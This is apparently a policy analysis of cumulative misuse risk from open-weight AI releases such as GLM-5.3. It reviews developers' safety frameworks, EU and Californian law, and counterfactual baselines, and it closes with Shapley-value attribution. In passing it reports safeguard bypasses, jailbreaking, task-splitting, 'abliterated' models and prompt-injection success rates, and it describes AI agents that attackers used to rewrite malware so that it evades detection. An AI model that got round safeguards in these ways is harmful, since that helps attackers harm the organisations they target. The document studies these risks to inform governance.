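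In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected defenders access, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. In September, Anthropic examined the published GLM-5.3 model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 is strong at the same kind of autonomous hacking, and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

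*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded at 4% of tasks, while GLM-5.2 had succeeded at none. Anthropic's researchers also used the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to combine two known flaws into one attack. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost about $20.

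Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. Z.ai has the opposite interest, yet it reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Claude Mythos Preview in July. On 17 September, CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Claude Mythos Preview appeared less than five months before the GLM-5.3 weights, so on this one test the lag between closed and open models is still within the range AISI found for GLM-5.2. However, Anthropic had a stronger model by August, Mythos 5, which Z.ai itself credited with 78% on ExploitBench.

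Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a more mixed result from the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 attack scenarios and completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In separate tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that the company examined, code that the model remembered from training contributed to the answer. Such a model may do worse on private software that it has never seen, so gains on tests that use public code may not fully carry over to real attacks. Closed models also rely on memory in this way, so the finding is no reason to think the gap between open and closed models is wider than it looks.

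Risk creep, the gradual growth of risk through small steps, describes gpt-oss in 2025 better than it describes the summer of 2026. GLM-5.3 doesn't fit the pattern very well because it was a large step, which its developer announced before releasing the weights anyway. It would have exceeded a limit on how much one release may add to earlier open models if the limit had been based on ExploitBench scores, but not if it had been based on CyberGym scores. It would also have passed a comparison with the best closed models.

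### Has anyone traced real harm to open weights?

The 2025 Safety Report found that open-weight releases have contributed to harm from faked sexual images. There is much weaker evidence that they have contributed to harm from hacking with language models, even though the models' capabilities have grown quickly.

In early October 2026, Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the capability that made people fear Claude Mythos Preview, and that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos itself in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends. In his view, those who warned of crippled infrastructure had made a falsifiable prediction that was on course to be wrong.

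A rush of disclosures then revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including the code-hosting platform GitLab, in what people in the field call "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. On 30 October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for an expensive change in how the whole industry handles software.

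Neither development is conclusive. Lambert points out that cryptocurrency firms suffered large thefts long before these models existed. A wave of disclosures can also reflect defensive work, since flaws often become public because defenders found and reported them. Z.ai says its work with Chinese security teams uncovered 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and that only 53 of those flaws were public when it announced GLM-5.3. The count of disclosed flaws will rise as such backlogs are published, even if no criminal has used the model.

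The demonstrations show what is possible with open models. Lambert describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. He adds that finding the browser flaw is only one stage of a real attack, because the attacker still has to bring victims to the site. To illustrate the danger of open models, CBS News describes another test, in which the security company Mindgard spent a week getting a Kimi model to drop its restrictions. It also reports that a Hugging Face search for "abliterated", a term for models that someone has altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests, brings up more than 8,000 models. That is good evidence that people can easily get unrestricted models, but people download them for many reasons, and no one knows how many downloads led to a crime.

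The lack of traced attacks is evidence against the boldest predictions of immediate disaster. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that open weights have made attacks somewhat more common, because attacks that used an open-weight model would be hard to recognise as such. Anthropic recently found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It discovered this, and could ban the accounts, because Claude runs on systems it oversees. When an attacker plans a break-in with an open-weight model, the victim sees the break-in but usually not the model, and the developer sees neither. By the end of October, the GLM-5.3 weights had been public for just over nine weeks. For an attack to be traced to GLM-5.3 in that time, an attacker would have had to find and exploit a flaw, the victim would have had to notice, and an investigator would have had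 to identify the model from whatever traces the attacker left.

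## Do company policies and laws count the total?

Investigators can rarely trace an attack to an open-weight model, and nobody can recall a model once it is published, so a limit on total risk has to work before publication. Many leading developers decide what to release under a *safety framework*, a public document that lists the catastrophes the company wants to prevent, the capabilities that could cause them and the safeguards it will apply. Laws in the EU and California now rely on these documents. None of the provisions below requires anyone to add up the risk from all developers' releases. A few use a fixed baseline, which catches some of the growth in risk that a rolling baseline misses.

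By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The count includes borderline cases such as Amazon's framework, which mentions only "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search", a description that may or may not include rival models. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind go furthest, allowing each company to relax its own protections in response to what others have released.

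| Company and version | What it compares a model with | Would this stop a long series of small steps? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools of 2021 for its main biology threshold; competitors' models when it considers relaxing safeguards | Partly |
| Meta, version 2 | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Partly |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | A 2023 baseline before safeguards; competitors' models when it considers relaxing them | Partly |
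| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models, when it decides how well to guard weights | No |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models | No |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Publicly available research and existing tools | No |

### OpenAI's fixed threshold and its exception

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards for any model that reaches "High" capability, the level OpenAI tested gpt-oss against. In biology, the framework compares the help a model gives novices with a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. If OpenAI releases ten models, each slightly better than the last, it has to compare the tenth with the 2021 baseline, not with the ninth model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the new laws, keeps this baseline. When it published that framework in May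 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

A fixed threshold for each model doesn't limit the number of models below it. Suppose the threshold is 100 points on some test, and five developers each publish a model that scores 95. All five models are below the threshold, but together they may add more risk than one would, because they may have different strengths or reach different criminals.

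OpenAI also has an exception for what it calls marginal risk. If another developer releases a system with High capability or above and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. OpenAI sets demanding conditions for this:

- it has to confirm rigorously that the other release has happened;
- it has to judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
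- it has to acknowledge the change publicly;
- it has to stay more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it.

The last condition lets OpenAI lower its standards after a rival does, as long as they stay above the rival's. Suppose protection could be scored out of 100. If a rival releases a model that scores 60, OpenAI can drop to 61. If another rival then releases one that scores 40, OpenAI can drop to 41. Each time, OpenAI has to judge that the overall increase in risk is not meaningful, but the clause doesn't require it to add the second increase to the first.

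OpenAI's ordinary reviews take other companies into account, because its safety group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. A high baseline could justify more caution, because society has less room for further risk, or less caution, because OpenAI's own safeguards then achieve less. The exception for marginal risk follows the second reasoning.

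### Meta drops most of its "uniquely enable" test

Meta's rules matter more than most because the company has released so many open-weight models. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reached the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two published models could each help with the same attack, neither would meet that description, because an attacker without one could use the other. Meta could therefore have classed both as less than critical even if together they had made the attack possible. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test.

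Meta has since replaced most of this test. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta mainly assesses whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. If publishing or otherwise deploying the model could do so, it counts as high-risk, and Meta promises to deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to a moderate level. A model can substantially contribute even when another model could have done the same. Only one of the two routes to the critical level still uses the phrase "uniquely enable."

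Meta's baseline also appears to have changed. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described Meta as asking whether people could already achieve an outcome with existing tools, "including other frontier models". Meta now asks whether they could achieve it without general-purpose AI. It therefore no longer includes earlier open models in the baseline when deciding which catastrophes its framework covers.

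In its hacking tests, for example, Meta gives a model up to ten attempts at each of a set of simple capture-the-flag puzzles. If the model's success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta tests it on realistic attacks. One high-risk result is breaking into a simulated corporate network within ten attempts without setting off standard alarms. Before an open release, Meta also trains the model further to estimate what attackers could get out of it.

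These limits stay the same when a competitor publishes a stronger model. Kimi K3, the Chinese open model that completed the UK institute's simulated attack once in ten attempts, would have met the first half of the network condition if Meta's network were about as difficult as the simulated one. The existence of earlier models would not have changed that result.

Meta's rules still leave two gaps. Meta treats a model just below the high-risk level as safe to deploy broadly without specific safeguards against these catastrophes, and it sets no limit on how many such models may accumulate. It also says only that it "may" explore how a model works in combination with others, although separate tests are most likely to underestimate the risk a release adds when models are combined.

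The new wording may soon be tested. In August 2026 Meta said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Meta's framework calls for an updated risk report when a closed model becomes open. It also calls for results from comparable models, including other companies' models, and those results would help outsiders track the total.

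### Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Anthropic's 2025 policy combined two baselines. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the company compared a model's risk before safeguards with a fixed 2023 baseline. But it could lower the required safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, reasoning that the increase in risk "attributable to us would be small". The company's original 2023 policy had allowed weaker safeguards only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. Williams and colleagues date the broader permission to October 2024.

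Anthropic attached a promise to that permission that it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest in persuading the US government to reduce that risk. This is the closest any of the six companies came to taking responsibility for the total risk, though the promise left the government to reduce it. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, so these provisions describe its position in 2025, not its current one.

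Google DeepMind has also changed its wording. In February 2025 it said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September. It kept an exception for security, meaning the protection of weights against theft. Earlier, it could lower security if a model was not meaningfully different from widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September example covers only publicly available models with weaker security and omits the condition about severe risks. That condition offered little protection, since an open-weight model can contribute to much harm without anyone being able to demonstrate it. The announcement of this framework (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) has an April 2026 update, so the wording may have changed again.

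Microsoft's policy has the clearest rolling baseline for open models. It considers what a model adds to available tools, "including currently available open-weights models", so each new open release reduces the uplift that Microsoft will find in its next model. The comparison is only part of a wider assessment, so low uplift doesn't automatically clear a model.

### The case for a rolling baseline

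The companies have a serious argument. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models and criminals can switch freely between them. If one model has no safeguards, the other four companies' safeguards stop nobody, and the money they cost could have gone into patching software. Williams and colleagues find this argument intuitively reasonable, and Google DeepMind makes a version of it when it says some protections work only if the whole industry adopts them. A company that is alone in keeping expensive safeguards may also lose customers to its competitors. But a reputation for safety can attract both customers and staff.

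This reasoning is most convincing for protecting weights against theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a closed model if an equally good one is free to download. It is less convincing for publishing weights, because even a model that duplicates an older one can add risk, and the publisher can't reverse the decision.

To use the argument honestly, a company has to show that the rival model is as capable as it thinks, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not raise the total risk. According to Williams and colleagues, no company explained in its framework how it would do this. Even a company's own model is difficult to measure. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A rival's model is easier to check when its weights are public, because anyone can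 download and test it. The effect on the total risk is the hardest part to estimate.

Other industries also judge a new risk by how much it adds to existing ones, but usually under supervision. Biosecurity officials sometimes accept the argument that one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if several already do, but those laboratories must follow strict rules that a regulator enforces. An aviation regulator would be unlikely to let an airline cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more passenger deaths.

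Adding up the risk would be of limited use without a limit to compare it with, and most companies haven't set one in measurable terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice, but outsiders can't tell whether it has exceeded an unstated limit.

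### European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to send its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

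Both sets of duties apply to each company individually and to its own framework. If that framework uses a rolling baseline, the company can keep every promise in it and still add to a growing total risk. The AI Office is better placed than any single company to notice this because it receives frameworks from many companies.

The threshold for harm also matters. OpenAI's framework for these laws includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage "arising from a single incident". In the earlier invoice fraud example, criminals deceive 500 firms a month. If each firm lost $200,000, the fraud would cost $1.2 billion a year, but no single incident would come near the $1 billion threshold.

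The Code treats security and safety separately. Williams and colleagues read its security commitment as allowing companies to judge risk relative to open models. They find it less clear whether companies may do the same for safety, meaning the safeguards against harmful use and behaviour. The security rule makes sense when applied to one model at a time, for the reason given above about theft. But as open models improve, the comparison applies to more closed models, and their developers have less reason to guard them.

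The Code also refers to "similarly safe or safer" models, a category defined by comparison with another model. The effect on the total depends on which models can serve as the reference. If model B qualifies by comparison with A, C by comparison with B, and so on, small tolerated differences can add up, as they do with software upgrades. If the reference model must have had its own full assessment, and only A has had one, developers have to compare every later model with A, and the differences can't add up. This works only if full assessments use a fixed limit. Otherwise each new assessment could start another series of comparisons from a higher level of risk.

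### Government testing in the United States

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has mainly responded to foreign open-weight models by testing them. In 2026 it tested at least three from China: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Once a model is published, evaluators can test the same weights an attacker would use and don't need the developer's permission, but their results come too late to affect the release. CAISI's ranking of GLM-5.3 came 23 days after Z.ai published the weights.

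These tests are the closest thing to a public record of how open models have progressed. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include scores on the same hacking test, so they show the size of the gap between the two models. A long series of such scores would reveal growth in capability that separate assessments could miss, but it would not measure risk.

Some in the American debate also cite foreign releases as a reason to publish more. In an August 2026 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that American open models are critical to challenging those of DeepSeek and Moonshot, and urged Washington to support them, Fortune reported. This is a company's position, not government policy. The argument has a real basis, because Chinese weights remain available even if an American developer withholds its own. But Chinese developers could say the same about American models. If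 developers in each country compare their next release only with the other country's last one, both can conclude that each release adds little risk.

### Scaling duties to the distance from closed models

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a 2026 proposal by Z.ai and Concordia AI, would make a developer's duties depend on how its model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. A model at the same level would need standardised tests and shared safety guidance. One well below would need only simplified tests and self-governance by the industry and the open-source community.

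This puts the most effort into releases that could introduce a new danger, and it spares small developers from expensive audits. The rule limits how close open models can get to closed ones without stricter checks, but the total can keep rising as fast as closed models improve. Suppose the best closed model scores 40 on a hacking test this year, 60 next year and 80 the year after, and open models stay 30 points behind, which we count as "well below". Every open release then qualifies for the lightest checks, while the open score climbs from 10 to 50.

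A constant gap between closed and open models offers some protection, because defenders who get a powerful closed model first can find and fix flaws before an open model reaches the same level. Defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview had several months to do this before GLM-5.3 appeared. How much this helps depends on how many of the fixes reach the hospitals and small firms that are slow to update their software.

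The proposal also sets fixed "red lines" for hacking, biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, and tells developers to suspend the release of any model that crosses one. It recommends stricter thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and takes into account how much harm society can absorb. If developers kept to the red lines, a series of small increases in risk would eventually stop, however far ahead the closed models were. But as with OpenAI's and Meta's thresholds, developers could still release many models that fall just below the red lines.

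Only the advice to review cumulative trends covers the whole series of releases. It doesn't specify how often to do this, who should combine different developers' results or what total would be too high. The more specific instructions for retesting apply when a developer changes its own model, such as by adding training data or tools, not when other companies release theirs. If a review found that a published model had become unacceptable, the developer would need measures outside the model, because the weights would stay in circulation.

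The proposal presents Z.ai's own staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, because security partners could test the model before anyone could download it. That order gives defenders time to prepare, but Anthropic's later tests of the published model showed that it didn't produce durable safeguards.

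## How much risk would remain if no weights were released?

A regulator who wanted to limit the total risk from open releases would first have to separate it from the risk that closed models and other tools would create anyway. In the example of developers A to E, each release added one unit of risk, and risk ended 5 units above the fixed-date baseline. If closed models and other tools alone would have raised risk by 2 units over the same period, cumulative open-weight risk is 5 − 2 = 3 units.

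The risk that would remain if no weights were released is hard to estimate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much *counterfactual* risk open models will pose compared with closed ones, meaning how much harm they will add to what would have happened anyway.

### What misusers would still have

Closed models are the most obvious alternative for someone who can't get open weights to misuse. They can *jailbreak* a closed model by wording requests so that it gives help it would normally refuse, split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent, or use false accounts. Anthropic described five cases of possible biological misuse of its model Claude. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users had bypassed regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research.

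If no weights were released, some misusers might steal a closed model's weights. In a letter supporting open models, Microsoft (2026) and other companies argue that closed models "can be breached". A thief would escape the developer's monitoring, as someone running an open model does. There is little public evidence on how often this would happen. Even a good estimate of how often weights are stolen today would be too low for this scenario, because thieves would have more reason to steal weights if they couldn't download a comparable model.

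A government could train its own model. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Withholding weights would do little to reduce that risk, but few criminal groups could afford to train such a model.

Misusers would also still have search engines, ordinary hacking software and human experts. Zhang notes that when OpenAI tested laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting for gpt-oss, the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts. A group that already has an expert might gain little from a model on such questions, but one without an expert could gain a lot. Without open weights, that group would have to get past a closed model's safeguards to get this help.

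### Turning the alternatives into a number

An assessor can estimate the remaining risk by asking what people who now misuse open models would do instead:

$$\text{remaining risk} = C + O \times m \times (1 - b)$$

Here $O$ is the harm above the baseline that people now do with open models, $m$ is the share of $O$ that would move to closed models or other new tools, and $b$ is the share of the moved harm that safeguards and bans would then stop. $C$ is the harm above the baseline that people already do with closed models and other new tools, which would continue.

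If one unit stands for 100 deceived firms a month, the 5 units in the example are 500 firms. Suppose the fraudsters used open models against all of them, so $C$ is zero. Without open models, the fraudsters who deceived 400 of these firms would switch to closed models, and the companies running those models would stop half of that fraud. The other fraudsters would go back to the tools of the baseline year and add nothing beyond the baseline. That leaves 200 deceived firms a month, or 2 units.

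The result depends heavily on how well closed models are protected. If their developers stopped 90% of the fraud that moved to them, only 0.4 units would remain, and cumulative open-weight risk would be 4.6. If they stopped none of it, 4 units would remain, and cumulative open-weight risk would be 1. The five open models are the same in both cases. Poor safeguards on closed models can therefore produce a low estimate for open models even if the open models are harmful.

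The formula also assumes that a fraudster who switches does as much harm as before. The best closed models are more capable than open ones, so the fraudsters who get through might do more harm.

OpenAI had to make a similar comparison when it tested gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of o3, one that doesn't refuse harmful requests, as an upper bound on what a misuser could get from the closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting up the task. Testers could get a lower bound by running the public version without trying to get around its safeguards. The difference between the two results would show how much depends on the safeguards, but not how many misusers would get past them.

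### Never publishing, stopping and holding back

A world "without open weights" may mean that nobody ever published any, that everyone stops publishing them from a certain date, or that one developer withholds its weights while others keep publishing theirs. The table applies each meaning to the example, assuming that the strongest tool criminals can get determines the level of risk.

| What changes | Open models criminals can still use | Risk today | Reduction from 5 | Decision it informs |
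|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever published weights | None | 2 | 3 | How to judge open publication as a whole, and how much risk to divide among the releases |
| Everyone stopped after C's release | A, B and C | 3 | 2 | Whether an earlier moratorium would have been worthwhile |
| Everyone stops today | A to E | 5 | 0 | Whether to impose a moratorium now |
| Only E held back | A to D | 4 | 1 | Whether E should have published |

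A ban today could only prevent further growth in risk, because people already have copies of the released weights. It could not remove the 3 units of cumulative open-weight risk. The figure for one developer is also a poor guide to the total. If C alone had withheld its weights, risk today would still be 5, because D and E published stronger models.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues against spending political effort on a ban now. The essay predicts that criminals will use open models for damaging but limited attacks, and that governments will then ban such models before anything much worse happens. The ban would leave already public models in circulation, so this plan depends on those models being capable of only limited damage. The main risk, which the essay acknowledges, is that bioterrorism attempts are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a smaller attack might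 not come first as a warning.

Some US officials have reportedly considered a narrower measure, banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. The ban would not remove any weights from circulation. Amodei opposes it and points out that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

China has proposed something closer to a halt. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft rules from October 2026 that would restrict exports of the technology behind the most advanced models. The criteria include having at least two trillion parameters and ranking in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Foreigners could still use the models through websites and APIs. By 25 October, state media had reported that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax could take their models overseas (Stan, 2026,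 *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Criminals can still download earlier Qwen models and GLM-5.3, so withholding the new weights reduces today's risk only if the new model would have given criminals something those models do not.

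### Misuse of closed models

There is good evidence that people would still misuse AI if no weights were available, because many already misuse closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer recognised it.

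Anthropic also found several criminals it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Attackers in this network also stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI model, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider that carefully checks new customers can still miss an attacker using a real customer's key.

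These attackers chose Claude even though they could have downloaded an open model. That suggests they found Claude more capable or more convenient, and that they would have carried out their attacks even if no open models had existed. Their attacks belong in $C$, the part of the remaining risk that doesn't depend on anyone switching. But Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such misuse is.

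*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so 832 is not a count of all misuse, and it does not measure the damage done.

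Hackers use open-weight models too. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found attackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. It is unclear how much the published weights contributed, because DeepSeek also offers its models as an online service. We also can't compare the number of attacks using open models with the number using closed ones by counting known cases, because attacks with downloaded weights are much harder to trace.

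### How well closed models' safeguards hold

The other large unknown is how much misuse closed developers would stop. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. This figure concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. It is therefore only a rough guide to how well safeguards would stop a user who openly asks for help with a crime.

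Repeated attempts greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. If attempts were independent, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts would imply about a 7% chance per attempt and a 97% chance of at least one success in fifty. Filtering requests alone would therefore not stop a patient attacker, but a developer that also bans suspicious accounts could do so long before the fiftieth attempt.

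The strongest closed models may be better protected. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, and says their safeguards greatly reduce what they will do for attackers. The only misuse of these models in its report was one case of illicit *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. The techniques that bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings and may have missed some misuse. If the findings are right, misusers without open weights would mostly have to rely on older or weaker closed models, so comparing an open model with the best closed one would overstate the remaining risk.

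### What defenders and researchers would lose

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why an assessor has to consider the benefits of open weights as well as the risks. The company's investigators had to submit real attack commands, which closed models blocked, so they used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI helped them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when such work would usually take days. Because they ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, no attacker data or stolen credentials left the company during the analysis.

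Without any open models, OpenAI's agents could still have carried out the attack, but the investigators would have lost the tool that worked.

Defenders might have found another option. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic now has a verification programme that lets defenders use its models for some work it would otherwise block. If Hugging Face could have registered with such a programme beforehand, it might have avoided the delay, but it would still have had to send sensitive data to another company. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves.

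To include such benefits in the estimate, an assessor has to assume that neither defenders nor attackers have open models. Suppose banks use open models to prevent 50 deceptions a month in the fraud example. Without those models, the 50 deceptions would succeed, so the remaining risk would be 2.5 units instead of 2, and cumulative open-weight risk would be 2.5 units instead of 3.

Without released weights, safety researchers would find it harder to work out why a model gave a particular answer. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes a closed model as a hidden procedure that may change the user's text, combine several language models and edit the answer. A researcher who gets a strange answer can't be sure which part produced it. With the weights and the code to run them, the researcher can calculate the probability the model gives to every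 possible next piece of text. Some of this work could continue if closed developers gave trusted researchers direct access to their weights, but the developers would choose who could examine their products.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) adds that auditors can probe open models for hidden flaws, and that businesses can adapt them without showing private data to the developer. By August 2025, people had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Qwen. The same article argues that even the best models of the time gave bad actors negligible advantages. The hacking results of 2026 make that claim much harder to defend.

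Many of these benefits, such as privacy and competition, do not reduce the risk of misuse, so they don't belong in the risk estimate. A government deciding whether to restrict open weights would have to weigh them separately, with little data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy and inferred their likely value from older research on open science and open-source software.

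How much open models help defenders also depends on the type of attack. The companies that signed the letter with Microsoft argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more. He worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, so his objection is stronger for biology than for hacking.

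### A world nobody can observe

The most serious objection to the no-open-release baseline is that closed models would have developed differently. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), closed developers often adopt techniques and safety measures that others first developed on open models. Without open weights, closed models might therefore have been less capable, which would lower the remaining risk, or less well protected, which would raise it.

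Closed models can also influence open ones. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that American companies accuse several Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. Moonshot denies that the improvements in Kimi K3 came from distillation. If some open models did gain their abilities from closed ones, protecting closed models better would also reduce the risk from open models.

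Developers A to E would probably still have existed, and they might have trained the same models and sold access to them, as China's draft rules would still allow. If one of them had monitored its customers poorly, criminals would have had an easy alternative and the remaining risk would have been higher. An assessor therefore has to say whether the baseline treats these models as online services or removes them completely. Treating them as services isolates the effect of publishing the weights, while removing them also counts the effect of the separate decision to build the models.

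If no weights had been released, even the target of an attack might not have existed. Hugging Face might have been a much smaller company without open models to share.

An assessor can still give a range. Suppose the evidence in the fraud example shows that between half and all of the fraud would move to closed models, and that their developers would stop 40% to 60% of it. At the low end, fraudsters would try to deceive 250 firms with closed models and succeed with 100. At the high end, they would try 500 and succeed with 300. Between 1 and 3 units of risk would remain, so cumulative open-weight risk would be between 2 and 4 units. If differences in how closed models developed could also change the remaining risk by one unit either way, the range would widen to between 1 and 5. Even the wider range would show that open releases added some risk.

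Nobody has published comparable ranges for real attacks. The documented misuse of Claude shows that some hacking risk would remain, but not what share of the total it would be. The 2025 Safety Report found that the contribution of open models to faked sexual images is clearer.

If open releases slow down, it may become easier to estimate what share of misuse would move to closed models. VOA reports that new American limits on overseas computing could push Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027. If Moonshot lost all access to overseas computing, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. If the best closed models kept improving during such a gap, their developers could watch for attackers who had relied on open models. But those attackers would still have the old weights, so fewer would switch than if no weights had ever been published.

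## How would the Shapley value divide the risk among releases?

An estimate of cumulative open-weight risk is a single total, so a government that wants to hold developers to account also has to decide how much of that total to attribute to each release. In the running example, developers A to E raised risk from 0 to 5 units in steps of 1. Suppose again that criminals use the most dangerous model they can get. A's model on its own would then allow 1 unit of risk, B's would allow 2, and so on up to 5 for E's.

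*Order-of-release attribution* assigns each release the risk it added when it came out, so each developer is responsible for 1 unit. Companies use this rule when they compare a new model with everything already available. The shares add up to the correct total, but they depend on who published first. If E had published before the others, E would have been responsible for all 5 units and the other four for none, even though criminals would have the same models today.

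*Removal attribution* assigns each release the risk that would disappear if it alone were removed. Without E's model, risk would be 4 instead of 5, so the method assigns E 1 unit. Without any one of the other four, risk would still be 5, because E's model can do everything theirs can. The method therefore assigns nothing to A, B, C or D, which leaves 4 of the 5 units unassigned.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, avoids both problems by averaging over every possible order of the releases.

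### Averaging over every order

Shapley worked on *cooperative games*, which consist of a list of players and a function $v$ that gives a number for every set of players. Here the players are the releases, and $v(S)$ is the risk above the baseline if only the releases in $S$ existed. With no releases, $v$ is zero. If only A and C had published, $v$ would be 3, because criminals would use C's model.

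Take A and B alone. If A publishes first, it raises risk by 1 and B then adds another 1. If B publishes first, it raises risk by 2 and A adds nothing. On average A adds 0.5 and B adds 1.5, and these are their Shapley values. For $n$ releases the rule is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\right]$$

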